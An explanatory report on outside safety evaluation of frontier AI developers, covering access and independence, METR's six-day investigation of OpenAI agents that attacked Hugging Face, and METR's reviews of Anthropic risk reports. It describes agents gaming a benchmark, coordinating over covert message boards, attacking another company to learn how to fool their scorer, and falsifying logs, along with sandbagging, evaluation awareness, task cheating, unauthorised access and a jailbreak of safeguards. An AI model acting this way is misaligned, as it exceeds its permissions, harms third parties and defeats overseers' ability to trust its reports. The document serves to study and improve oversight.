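# Continuing arrangements between AI developers and outside safety evaluators

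## What outside evaluators do and how their arrangements with AI companies differ

An outside safety evaluator is an organisation that examines an AI company's models, safeguards or safety claims without being part of the company. "Developers" here means the few companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. Most evaluators are small nonprofits, and a few are government institutes. Until 2025 they mainly tested new models in the days or weeks before release. By late November 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI had also agreed to let evaluators' staff work inside the companies. It is still unclear whether this gives the public a better check than calling in an evaluator when a question arises, and much depends on contract terms, which differ between agreements.

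### Why a developer's own word is not enough

A developer knows how it trained a model, which tests the model failed and what its monitoring systems flagged while staff used the model internally. Everyone else sees the finished product and whatever the company chooses to publish, usually in a "system card", the document that accompanies a release. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier AI Auditing*, a proposal for an auditing profession, that publishing more would not close this gap, because some of the details would help criminals, some are trade secrets, and many take an expert to interpret. They propose that a third party review the confidential material and give the public its assessment, as auditors have long done with company accounts.

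A developer that judges the safety of its own model also has a financial reason to read the evidence favourably, because it earns money once the model is released. Brundage and colleagues describe pressure on safety teams to narrow their tests or sign off early to meet a launch date. Even when they act in good faith, close-knit teams are prone to explaining warnings away. Brundage and colleagues draw a comparison with the certification of the Boeing 737 MAX. Two of the aircraft crashed, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. The US aviation regulator had delegated so much of its work that Boeing certified 96% of the aircraft's parts itself, and 39% of the Boeing employees whose job was to represent the regulator reported undue pressure from management. The comparison is better evidence of the danger of self-checking than of what should replace it, because aviation had detailed standards to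 certify against and AI mostly lacks them.

Developers accept much of this. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) lists blind spots and "self-confirmation" among the reasons for inviting outsiders in. But even an honest evaluator can miss what a developer would find, because evaluators have a fraction of a developer's staff and computing power. When OpenAI wanted to know how dangerous a malicious user could make gpt-oss, a model it was about to publish for anyone to download and modify, it judged that few organisations outside the large AI companies could run the experiment. It ran the experiment itself and asked outsiders to criticise the method, and their criticism changed the final version.

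### The main evaluators

Brundage and colleagues estimated at the start of 2026 that the specialised nonprofits and government institutes together employed only a few hundred people full-time on the safety of the most capable models. The names that recur are these:

- METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a US nonprofit that measures how long and difficult a task a model can complete on its own, and reviews developers' risk assessments.
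- Apollo Research concentrates on deception, that is, on whether models mislead the people who train and use them.
- Transluce works largely from a model's internals, the numerical activity inside the network, as well as from its answers.
- Redwood Research studies safeguards that should hold even if a model works against its operators; one of its employees joined one of METR's for a three-week attack on OpenAI's internal monitoring system, which METR published in October 2026.
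- SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, tests whether models could help someone to cause biological harm.
- The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) is a government body with over 100 technical staff and about £66 million a year.
- The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), formerly the US AI Safety Institute, does similar work with far fewer resources.

### What an evaluator can check

A check on *capabilities* measures what a model can do when someone tries to get the most out of it. For instance, miclchen reports in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* that SecureBio ran its biology tests on two unreleased versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 from 2 to 9 April 2026. These tests did not measure whether the model would do harm unprompted.

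That is a matter of the model's *tendencies*, especially its tendency to act against instructions. Tendencies are harder to test because a model may behave differently when it detects a test. It may even deliberately score below its real ability, which evaluators call sandbagging. OpenAI therefore let several organisations read GPT-5's chain of thought before its release. The chain of thought is the text a model produces while working towards an answer, and it may be the only place where sandbagging is visible.

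*Safeguards* are the refusals, filters and monitors meant to prevent misuse of a model's capabilities. An evaluator's findings about them apply only to the version tested. UK AISI's experts found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, a technique that bypasses its safeguards across the board, in six hours. OpenAI reported that it had then fixed the problem, but the institute could not properly test the final configuration. Transformer complained in *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) that the public had only OpenAI's word that the problem was fixed.

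Outside evaluators can also check *the company's adherence to its own rules*. Most large developers have published safety policies that set out which tests they will run and at what level of danger they will add protections or hold a model back. If a policy promises certain tests before staff begin using a new model, only records and interviews can show whether the tests took place on time. Outsiders have carried out this check less than any other. Brundage and colleagues knew of no explicit outside assessment of a leading developer's safety culture in January 2026. In November the blogger thezvi noted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that none of the four assessments OpenAI had just agreed to covers whether the company keeps its own commitments.

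People often call all of this "auditing", which overstates what the evaluators do. Brundage and colleagues define an *evaluation* as measuring or describing something, a *verification* as confirming a specific claim, and an *audit* of a developer as doing both rigorously, against relevant standards and with deep access to non-public information. They judged that auditing in that full sense did not exist at the end of 2025, although they counted METR's first review of an Anthropic risk report among the earliest audits at the lowest of their four levels of assurance.

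### Forms of arrangement

The most common form is the *pre-deployment evaluation*, a test of a nearly finished model shortly before its public release. Evaluators have little time for these tests. According to published figures collected by miclchen, METR had two weeks for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025 and did most of its work on Claude 3.7 Sonnet in one week, while UK AISI received an early snapshot of Claude Sonnet 4.5 seven days before the launch.

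In a *review of a risk report*, the evaluator assesses whether the evidence supports the developer's written case for how dangerous its systems are and why its safeguards suffice. In October 2025 METR reviewed Anthropic's report on sabotage, the risk that its models might covertly undermine the work they are given. METR received existing internal documents and written answers to its questions, and interviewed key employees. A reviewer can examine issues that tests of a model can't, but starts from the developer's framing.

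A *one-off investigation* concerns a single event or question and ends with its report. The best-known example came after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, in July 2026. METR published its findings on the agents' behaviour on 26 August.

Under a *continuing arrangement*, the evaluator has ongoing or repeated access and doesn't have to negotiate again for each question. OpenAI's voluntary agreement with CAISI comes close to this. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that OpenAI and CAISI had worked together for more than a year by September 2025. Their work had expanded from measuring dangerous capabilities to looking for security flaws, and CAISI found two in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer on the user's behalf.

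An *embedded evaluator* has staff who work inside the developer and have access to some of its internal systems and people. Since October 2026, six METR employees have had office space and company hardware at Anthropic, and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. This is *employee-level access*, which was more than any other developer had publicly given an outside evaluator by then.

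An evaluator can be embedded without having a long-term agreement, or the reverse. Embedding describes where the evaluator works and what they can access, while continuity describes how long the agreement lasts and who can reopen it. One of OpenAI's "embedded" engagements, Transluce's, runs for six weeks by thezvi's account, whereas a government institute can return to a developer's models for years without working on site. OpenAI itself acknowledged that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet, in a statement quoted in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), so the label alone is a poor guide to what an evaluator can find out.

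### Access and independence

*Access* means what an evaluator may see and use, and whom it may question. Brundage and colleagues sort it into levels. With black-box access, the evaluator sends the model inputs and reads the outputs. Gray-box access adds a partial view of how the model reaches an answer, such as the chain of thought. White-box access covers the whole network, including its weights, the numbers set in training that determine how the model behaves. A separate category, "outside-the-box" access, covers everything around the model, including training data, source code, logs, internal documents, and versions without safeguards. An evaluator checking whether a company follows its own rules needs outside-the-box access most and could do without the weights. At the start of 2026, most evaluators had only black-box access.

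*Independence* means that neither the evaluator's conclusions nor the public's chance of hearing them depends on the developer's goodwill. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, Anthropic defines independent evaluators as having no stake in the company and no financial or operational dependence on it, and lists freedom to publish as a separate condition. For a reader outside the company the two are hard to separate, because an evaluator who needs permission to publish can tell the public only what the developer allows, even if the evaluator has no financial ties to it. The contract terms that OpenAI disclosed in November 2025 required written permission to publish, though the company also said that it never makes payment depend on an assessment's result. Dependence can also be less obvious, since an evaluator who hopes to test the next model has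 a reason to judge the current one leniently.

An evaluator can have inside access to a company's models without the freedom to publish, or the reverse, and METR has worked both ways. In 2023 it worked with unreleased versions of GPT-4, but under a non-disclosure agreement and with no right to reveal its findings. In February, March and June 2025 it published evaluations of models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen, which it marks "No company involvement". Those companies could not stop or edit the reports, but they also did not show METR training records or answer its questions.

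### From GPT-4 to early 2025

The GPT-4 tests were among the first of their kind. METR was then ARC Evals, a team within the nonprofit Alignment Research Center, and became a separate nonprofit under its present name in December 2023. METR's public account of the work on GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude is dated 17 March 2023. The team had several early versions of GPT-4, but it could not fine-tune them (train them further on particular tasks to bring out hidden abilities) and never had the version that OpenAI released. OpenAI acknowledged in its system card that reliably judging the released model's risky capabilities would require both fine-tuning and access to that final version.

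The public record in 2024 suggested that the leading AI companies had endorsed outside evaluation in principle but were hardly using it. METR seemed to have had no special access to their models since testing GPT-4 and Claude 2 in the first half of 2023, though many people concerned with AI safety assumed at the time that it had standing access. The one recent case of a developer sharing an unreleased model with a specialised evaluator was between Google DeepMind and UK AISI, and the sharing was minimal.

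METR corrected the misunderstanding that year. It wrote that nobody should consider it to have audited GPT-4 or Claude, because its work on them had consisted of informal pilots or research collaborations, without the access a proper evaluation needs or any formal expectation that the results would affect release decisions. It wanted formal arrangements with access commitments but did not have them. METR's home page still carried that admission in December 2025.

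Testing before release became more regular from the summer of 2024. In August, The Decoder's *OpenAI gives US government early access to new frontier AI models* reported that OpenAI had promised the US AI Safety Institute early access to its next model. METR's list of publications shows work in partnership with developers on GPT-4o, o1-preview, o1 and two versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet between August 2024 and the end of January 2025.

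In the middle of this run, on 17 January 2025, METR published *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, which argued that testing models just before release, as METR itself was doing, was too late. Testing before release makes sense for cars, toys and medicines because they mainly endanger customers, who aren't exposed until the product is on sale. A powerful AI model can endanger outsiders while the developer still has sole access to it. Someone may steal it, or employees may misuse it without anyone outside knowing it exists. The model may also pursue aims that nobody intended, either during training or in *internal deployment*, the developer's use of a model inside the company, where it could sabotage research or copy itself out of the company's control. A test just before release does little about theft and comes after the other harms would have happened. Halting the work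 doesn't remove the risk either, because a trained model can still be stolen after the developer withdraws it from the public.

METR called these tests likely necessary but insufficient, and did not want developers to drop them. It asked developers to forecast capabilities before training, test for dangerous ones before widespread internal use, strengthen security and internal monitoring, and disclose how they make such decisions. It also asked for independent experts to scrutinise these measures and for better protection for whistleblowers. It did not ask for embedded evaluators. Its argument is about when and where to look for risks, and a developer could do much of what it asks with its own staff.

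In January 2025 METR argued from what could happen and cited no case in which internal use had gone wrong. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, published on 20 July 2026, describes such a case, which arose during limited internal use of a model built for long-running tasks. Staff saw new kinds of failure that the company's pre-deployment evaluations had not caught, and OpenAI paused access to the model. This is one developer's account of its own system, though the admission is hardly self-serving. It supports METR's view that testing before release has limits, and the public learned of the failures because OpenAI chose to report them.

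## The six-day investigation at OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, AI agents in an internal OpenAI test attacked another company, Hugging Face. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack, using a set of exercises called ExploitGym. It launched tens of thousands of agents, each a copy of a model that works through a task on its own with software tools, and intended them to work in isolation. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) later established that about 1,200 of them had found a way to leave each other messages. About 700 took part in the attack. Many of the agents had received exercises that had no legitimate solution because of an unintended flaw in ExploitGym. Within hours they had worked out the answers another way. But they expected an automated scorer to read their logs and fail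 them for cheating, and they began looking for ways to fool it.

One of the investigation's main findings was that the agents broke into Hugging Face mainly for clues about how the scorer worked. This corrected the first public account. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, written before the investigators had published anything, gave the motive as stealing the answers. In Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*, Ajeya Cotra of METR compared the agents to students who steal an answer key, then hunt for the surveillance footage that could expose them and try to swap it. Trying to hide the cheating is more worrying than theft alone, because developers also rely on automated checks of agents' logs to notice misbehaviour. OpenAI had never switched on the check that the agents feared, so the agents could have cheated successfully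 without attacking anyone.

### From the attack to publication

The attack on Hugging Face lasted from 11 July to 13 July, when Hugging Face cut the agents off. OpenAI concluded on 20 July that its own agents had probably been responsible. By then, according to The Decoder, Hugging Face had contacted the FBI. OpenAI announced that METR would assess the models' behaviour, and the two agreed terms on 29 July.

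The team consisted of Cotra; Hjalmar Wijk, METR's chief scientist; and Ryan Greenblatt, Redwood Research's chief scientist, who worked under contract to METR. They began on the evening of the agreement and expected to have two days in OpenAI's San Francisco offices. OpenAI invited them back for 5 and 6 August and again for 15 and 16 August, making six days in all. On 26 August they published their findings in a 91-page report, and OpenAI published its own 37-page report (page counts from Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face*, 2026).

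### The terms

The agreement limited the investigation to seven questions:

1. Which models took part, and was OpenAI already using them internally or only testing them?
2. What instructions did the agents have?
3. What did they do, and in what order?
4. How did they reason, and how did their reasoning change?
5. Did they take active steps to conceal what they were doing?
6. Did they collaborate to a significant extent, and how?
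7. Did the nature of the exercise contribute to the behaviour?

The first six questions closely follow ones that METR had published the day before the agreement, in a post on how to investigate such incidents. OpenAI asked for the seventh, which is reasonable because ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30–40% of its target programs are impossible to break into in the prescribed way. The seventh is the only question about a cause, and the cause it proposes lies outside OpenAI's models.

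OpenAI also chose the period the investigation covered, 26 June to 13 July. It told the investigators that on 26 June a model first gained administrator rights over the internal software store that the agents later misused, and that the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face took place on 13 July. The agents' logs supported the end date. Under the terms, the team could not check the start date, and in practice nearly everything it read dated from 7 July or later. In a talk at Black Hat, a security conference, OpenAI described two things that fell outside the investigation: agents' use of unauthorised message boards in training since May, and a compromise of its own infrastructure that continued after 13 July.

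The team could not assess OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, the quality of OpenAI's own inquiry or the fixes OpenAI planned. They also could not examine how the behaviour had arisen in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

OpenAI could not veto a general description of the scope and terms, which is why outsiders know them in detail. It could redact any other non-public information. When it did, the two sides tried to agree on wording that would show readers what kind of information was missing. The investigators put a "redaction summary statement" at the top of the report to disclose whether OpenAI had removed anything important without such wording, and they wrote there that it had not.

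OpenAI removed important context about how it had trained and used the main model involved, and the public version marks the gap. The team's private version contained more than 100 verbatim passages from the agents' chains of thought. OpenAI allowed 30 in the public version, so the team paraphrased some of the others. Readers of those paraphrases depend on the team's interpretation of text that even the team sometimes found obscure.

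OpenAI influenced Wijk and colleagues' report through comments on drafts as well as redactions. In response to the comments, the team made corrections and changed the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone. The redaction summary statement does not cover these edits. OpenAI drew on the team's work for its own report, but the team did not see that report before publication and did not check its claims.

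METR took no payment from OpenAI, in line with its standard policy. It accepted free use of OpenAI's models for the analysis, and the team valued that use at about $400,000.

### What each visit changed

The team's evidence was mainly the agents' messages and the transcripts, each of which logged one agent's reasoning and actions. Most transcripts were very long, often many millions of tokens (the word fragments a model processes). The investigators could read them only in OpenAI's offices, according to The Indian Express article *After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*.

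The team began its first visit with about 80 transcripts and 150,000 entries from the message board. When it asked for more, OpenAI supplied about 200 further transcripts and the full 1.2 million entries, most of which were fragments of files that the agents had split up to share. The full set arrived late on the final day. The team also interviewed about eight OpenAI researchers. In the draft it submitted on 1 August, the team wrote that it could not draw confident conclusions because it did not know how complete the data was or how OpenAI had selected it. If OpenAI had kept to the two days originally planned, the investigation would have ended with that draft.

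Two days later the team proposed a broader set of data that would have let them confirm they had seen all the relevant activity. They offered to go ahead without it if they could describe the limitation clearly. OpenAI took that option, saying that the broader data would take substantial extra time to assemble, and invited the team back to ask about the data they already had.

During the second visit, the team learned that OpenAI had picked the transcripts by searching for signs of particular steps in the intrusion. To test how much this selection had missed, they drew 100 messages at random from the board, found that 15 concerned the attack, and searched the 285 or so transcripts for the agents that had written them. They found the author of only three, and a more detailed search by OpenAI found six. OpenAI then repeated the test with about 300 messages about the attack, traced a quarter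 of them, and estimated the true share at roughly 30%. The report that the team had submitted on 7 August was therefore based on less than a third of the activity it was meant to explain. The team had warned in the report that they could be missing important events.

OpenAI responded by providing a fuller set of 1,196 transcripts for the third visit, which it selected with a simple search for agents that had used the message board. Some overlapped with the earlier transcripts, and the total came to about 1,300. The team repeated its test on 100 messages and found the exact action that had produced 93 of them and the likely author of six more. It concluded that it had a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board between 7 and 13 July. The test is persuasive because the team did not have to trust OpenAI's account of how it had chosen the transcripts, though OpenAI had also supplied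 the copy of the message board used in the test.

The fuller set changed the team's findings and its confidence in them. The team could now see which agents had written and read each message, and reconstruct how large joint projects had developed. It also found that agents had falsified parts of their own logs, showing one command while running another. At least 96 transcripts, about 7%, contained such falsifications, though all the ones the team found were small tests. Cotra told The Indian Express that the team learned how the agents had organised themselves only on the last day. All the graphs in the published report and most of its analysis come from the third visit.

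Throughout the investigation, the team lacked access to some evidence. An unreleased research model accounted for about 95% of the agents in the attack, and the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol for nearly all the rest. The team could not question the research model. OpenAI said that it had deactivated and encrypted the model after the incident and that its own researchers could not use it either. The investigators also could not retrieve data from OpenAI's systems themselves. They had to request it, and OpenAI sometimes refused. For example, OpenAI said it could not reconstruct the time of each action with the time and computing power available, so the team estimated the times from moments when an agent had checked the clock. OpenAI retrieved exact times for 20 actions as a check, and the estimates for those were accurate to within a few minutes.

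OpenAI deserves some credit for this. It let outside investigators into an ongoing inquiry, made nine researchers available in all, and raised the team's rate limit on its models from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute. When the team's own test revealed a gap in the data, OpenAI replicated the test and filled most of the gap. But the investigators could return only when invited, and a continuing arrangement might have given them a right to come back.

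### AI agents as investigators

The 1,300 transcripts were too long for three people to read in six days, although Cotra told The Indian Express that the three stayed until ten each night. They had agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack, do most of the reading.

The team ran twelve searches across all the transcripts, each for one kind of behaviour, such as deceiving humans or trying to warn them. For each search, GPT-5.6 Sol picked out relevant passages, explained them and rated their importance from one to five. Other agents read the highest-rated passages and a random sample of the rest, then wrote up conclusions. The humans read what these agents flagged, along with many messages and some randomly chosen stretches of transcript, but they did not manage to do this for every search. The agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, and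 the team did not have time to read much of what they wrote about large joint projects or team structures, both directly relevant to the question about collaboration.

Some of the agents' errors went unnoticed for a while. One agent left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. Wijk and colleagues caught these errors but expect that they missed others. Greenblatt wrote in August that the agents' output was "often missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand" (quoted in Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all*, 2026).

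The agents also tended to side with the agents they were reading about. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to Hugging Face under an innocuous description. The agent that summarised the episode did not make clear that this was deceptive. When the team asked a second agent to review the summary, it suggested that the first might have overstated the problem, since the attacker had the approval of other agents on the message board. Such a bias is harder to correct than random error because it skews the results in the same direction every time. In this investigation, it would tend to make the attackers look more innocent than they were, and perhaps more capable and better coordinated.

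Deliberate deception is a more speculative possibility. GPT-5.6 Sol had knowingly cooperated with other agents in forbidden activity during the attack, and the team could not rule out that it would mislead them about that activity. They did not see it lie in its analysis, but were not confident that they would have noticed. Cotra told Axios that they did not believe it had deceived them but had no way to confirm this.

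These weaknesses affect some findings more than others. The message board's existence and rough size are secure findings, because the messages survive and people read many of them. The figure of 700 attackers depends on how GPT-5.6 Sol sorted the transcripts, but a moderate error there would change little. The least secure findings are about what the agents did not do. For instance, the team reported finding no agent that succeeded in rewriting its past logs, and little sign of agents trying to evade detection by humans. These findings depend on searches that could miss things, and an early search for deception missed the falsified logs entirely. A later search, designed to find tampering, found the 96 cases but missed others, including one by the agent that had founded the message board.

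Estimates of the agents' motives also varied with the definition used. The published report states that at least 20% of agents expressed clear interest in tampering with their logs, while earlier, looser searches had put the share at around 50%.

The authors thought that a competent human with enough time would have avoided most of the agents' errors, but that an investigation of this size would have been completely infeasible without AI in the time they had. Much of the investigation's weakness therefore came from its short schedule. With more weeks, people could have read more of the transcripts themselves, although the transcripts were so long that even a much larger team would have had to delegate a good deal of the reading to AI.

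### Measured against METR's own description

METR's post of 28 July, written before the work began, is a convenient standard for judging the investigation. According to The Decoder, METR wanted an investigation to establish first what had happened and how far it went, and then its root cause in training. The table compares that description with what the team could do at OpenAI.

| | METR's description of a full investigation | The investigation at OpenAI |
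|---|---|---|
| Time | Weeks or months | Six days on site; four weeks from agreement to publication |
| Models | Investigators run every model involved and try to reproduce the behaviour | No access to the main model |
| Records | Complete transcripts, or the environments needed to reconstruct events | About 1,300 transcripts, covering a little over 90% of message-board activity from 7 to 13 July |
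| Staff | Interviews | Interviews with nine researchers |
| Training data | Automated searches for similar behaviour during training | Outside the scope |
| Causes | Tracing the behaviour to particular training runs, ideally by removing parts of the training data and observing the effect | Outside the scope |
| Remedies | A judgement on whether the planned fixes address the causes | Outside the scope |

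By the end, the investigators had come fairly close to having the records and interviews they needed, but they had no mandate to examine the causes of the behaviour or remedies for it. The most important limitation was their lack of access to the model. With access, they could have placed it in similar situations to test whether it behaves this way generally or only when it faces an unsolvable exercise. OpenAI may have had good reason to lock away a model that had just attacked another company, but its decision prevented outsiders from running this experiment, which would have been the most informative one. OpenAI says its own researchers could not run it either.

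METR had also written that narrower initial investigations could give the public basic facts sooner, and this investigation fits that description better. Four weeks after the agreement, the public knew how many agents had taken part, how they had coordinated and what their goal had been, but still had no outside assessment of whether it would happen again.

OpenAI itself examined why its safeguards had failed and how to prevent a recurrence, in its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*. It had engaged outside advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, to validate key findings. The report covered the whole two months of the incident, but in less depth than the investigators gave to one week. The outsiders who had permission to publish examined the attack on Hugging Face, so the public had to rely on OpenAI's account of how it lost control of its own systems.

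### The criticism and the investigators' defence

Buck Shlegeris, the chief executive of Redwood Research and so in effect a colleague of the investigators, thought the investigation's scope left out the most important part of the incident. He told The Indian Express that the agents' compromise of OpenAI's infrastructure was probably more important than the attack on Hugging Face for judging both how severe the incident was and whether OpenAI was fixing the problem. He seems right, because a developer's ability to contain its models depends on that infrastructure, and the agents' compromise of it lasted beyond the period under investigation.

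On 9 September Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry and, citing the investigators' report, accused OpenAI of having known about the agents' behaviour and let the tests continue. MeriTalk's *Hawley Opens OpenAI Probe Over Hugging Face Security Incident* pointed out that the investigators had not determined when OpenAI became aware of the behaviour. They did not have permission to review OpenAI's handling of the incident, so their report could neither confirm nor refute the accusation. Hawley also complained about the redactions and the lack of access to the main model.

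Others objected to how much control OpenAI kept. Representative Greg Casar wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that six days of supervised access for "hand-picked investigators" did not amount to public release, according to Mother Jones' *Don't be fooled—Congress isn't cracking down on OpenAI* (2026). Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI employee who is now chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, a policy research group, rejected trade secrecy as an excuse. She told The Indian Express that outsiders get access to nuclear and aircraft systems, even though companies in those industries also care about their intellectual property.

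Some critics did not consider the report independent. They argued that OpenAI could delete what it did not like and, if the result displeased it, could decline to invite METR, Redwood or anyone else next time. They did not blame the authors, who had disclosed the terms. They wanted OpenAI to stop taking credit for independence it had not granted, and suggested a law requiring outside investigations of incidents above a set level of severity.

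Wijk and colleagues had anticipated much of this in a footnote. They wrote that METR's work relies on good relationships with companies, and that they did not want to discourage developers from sharing information about serious incidents or calling in outsiders. They acknowledged that these concerns had affected judgement calls during drafting, editing and redaction, but stood by their substantive conclusions. They also said that OpenAI had been very forthcoming and had set a strong precedent. OpenAI, too, called the work an important precedent and promised to use what it had learned to support future investigations better.

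The findings lend the authors some support, since a team bent on pleasing OpenAI would hardly have published that 700 of its agents had attacked another company together, or that agents had learned to falsify the logs that investigators depend on. But the authors also admit in the footnote that the hope of future access influenced how they wrote. They did not list the judgement calls it affected, so readers cannot tell whether it changed a few adjectives or how prominently an awkward finding appeared.

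## METR's repeated reviews of company risk, 2025 to 2026

The investigators at OpenAI had six days and could return only by invitation. METR, by contrast, published five reviews of Anthropic's risk reports between October 2025 and November 2026. For most of that time, METR had no standing presence inside Anthropic and worked with what the company agreed to send. Because it returned to the same company, and sometimes to the same piece of evidence, the reviews give some idea of what an evaluator gains by coming back.

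### How METR reviews a risk report

The first review was a trial run for both sides. Anthropic had written the report as practice for duties that its own safety policy might later impose, as Bowman, Wagner and colleagues explain in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). An appendix to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes the procedure, much of which METR used again in the next two reviews:

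1. Anthropic gave a small METR team the full text of its report and marked the passages it planned to remove before publication.
2. It added internal documents, including a draft critique of the report by one of its own teams.
3. METR sent written questions and followed up on the answers that mattered most.
4. METR spoke to employees, partly to check the written answers.
5. METR judged whether the evidence for each main claim was clear and complete, whether the reasoning held, and whether it agreed. It graded its objections as minor, significant or critical. A critical objection is one that would probably change the report's main conclusion.
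6. METR tried to mark each conclusion that rested on private evidence, and Anthropic checked the text for confidential information before METR published it.

Because METR had the full text, it could tell the public whether the removals were reasonable. It thought they were, since the missing details would mostly have helped competitors. METR asked Anthropic to summarise the removed information about the difference in computing power between Claude Opus 4 and an earlier model, because METR's own view of Opus 4 depended on that information, and Anthropic added a summary.

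The written questions included an "assurance checklist" of assumptions that METR needed to make but could not check. For each one, Anthropic had to provide an *attestation*, a formal statement of whether it could confirm the assumption, with a brief explanation. The assumptions included that nobody had trained the model in a way that would silently weaken a dangerous ability, and that nobody had observed the model deliberately underperforming at any stage of training. METR asked Anthropic to let its employees see the answers, and it wanted to interview people who had not yet seen them, to look for contradictions. It had managed only one such interview by the time of publication. It noticed no substantial inconsistency, but one interview is weak evidence that a whole company's answers are accurate. METR was also unable to publish the answers, so readers know what it asked but not which assumptions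 Anthropic confirmed.

METR's checklist asked whether training had put pressure on the model's chain of thought. If training penalises a model for writing down bad intentions, the model may learn to leave them out, and its reasoning then reveals less. Anthropic first answered, apparently in good faith, that the pressure had been negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. METR prompted this correction without inspecting any training records. Had it accepted the original checklist, it would have relied on a mistaken answer.

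### Sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and Opus 4.6

In the first report, Anthropic assessed the risk that sabotage by a model would contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. It put this risk at "very low but not negligible" for Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. It considered nine ways sabotage might happen, such as planting hidden flaws in code to help a future model or poisoning that model's training data. Anthropic based its conclusion on three general claims: Opus 4 was unreliable at long and complex tasks, it could not hide its reasoning while doing them, and it was unlikely to have dangerous goals that persisted across conversations.

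METR agreed with the conclusion and mostly agreed with the second and third claims. Its main objection was that hiding a bad motive may not be a complex task. A model could learn in training to hide such motives out of habit, without any planning that a monitor could read. It might also recognise a test without reasoning about it, and behave well as a result. Evaluators call this recognition *evaluation awareness*. METR considered both unlikely to matter much in a model as limited as Opus 4.

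An earlier draft of METR's review listed six significant issues and 17 minor ones. The final version listed three significant issues and nine minor ones. Anthropic had evidently responded to much of the criticism, but readers could not see which weaknesses it had fixed.

METR changed this in the second review. In February 2026 Anthropic sent it a sabotage report on a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6. METR also received the five passages that Anthropic withheld from the public, a draft of the internal critique, and answers to more than two dozen questions. It sent back a draft review on 25 February, and Anthropic had revised its report by 3 March. METR then published a review of each version. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which covers the revised version, lists the objections that METR dropped, including two significant and six minor ones. METR (2026) advises readers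 to use the review of the first version because it assesses the report as Anthropic originally sent it. Readers with both versions can judge Anthropic's reasoning before and after METR's corrections.

METR had published a developer's response to its advice once before, after advising OpenAI on its gpt-oss experiments. According to METR's *Updates*, the summary it published on 23 October 2025 covers its recommendations and OpenAI's follow-up.

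METR again agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low but not negligible, though its doubts had grown. Anthropic claimed that the model was very unlikely to be capable of hiding dangerous goals from the company's tests. METR marked itself "uncertain" about this, a stronger dissent than any in the first review. Anthropic relied heavily on artificial scenarios, some of them designed to tempt the model into misbehaving, and METR expected the model to recognise many of them as artificial. METR had raised this concern in October, but now it also had examples of bad behaviour. On one set of long programming tasks, for instance, Opus 4.6 had cheated in more than 10% of METR's runs. None of the examples was severe, but METR suspected that Anthropic's tests had missed other problems of the same kind.

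Anthropic had published worrying results from a test of whether the model could complete a suspicious side task unnoticed during normal work. It told METR privately that the test had methodological problems and that the model was probably worse at this than reported. This made METR slightly less worried about the model's stealth but slightly more worried that Anthropic's other experiments contained undetected errors.

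METR also wrote that it would have been less confident in its verdict if the public had not already been using Opus 4.6 for weeks without major incidents. A later discovery makes that evidence look somewhat weaker. In January 2026, an early version of Opus 4.6 gained unauthorised access to another organisation's systems during a cybersecurity test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company's first search for such cases missed this one, and that it found the relevant transcripts only in August, while assembling material to share with METR. The incident happened in a test, not in public use, so it does not contradict what METR wrote. But the break-in went unrecognised for about seven months, and an absence of known incidents is weaker evidence if nobody is looking thoroughly. METR had made a related point in October 2025, when it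 recommended that Anthropic put more effort into collecting and documenting incidents so that a claim to have found none would be more convincing.

### The survey of 16 employees

One of METR's minor objections in March was that Anthropic might have put pressure on staff by following up on their survey answers. Anthropic had asked 16 employees whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. The company reported that none thought so. But three had at first answered that it was likely and two that it was already possible, and they changed their answers only after Anthropic contacted them.

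Two months later METR returned to the survey, because Anthropic was using it as the main evidence for a different claim. In its general risk report of February 2026, the company argued that Opus 4.6, or any weaker Anthropic model, posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development in any field. The worry is that AI able to do research on its own could greatly speed up dangerous work, including the creation of more powerful AI.

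This time Anthropic gave METR the questionnaire itself, summaries of the follow-up conversations, an internal review of the report, and some results from its monitoring for signs that AI progress was speeding up. METR also drew on the private answers it had received for the previous review. In METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), it found several faults in the survey:

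- The most cautious answer on offer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. An employee who thought the chance was 1% and one who thought it was 45% would have ticked the same box.
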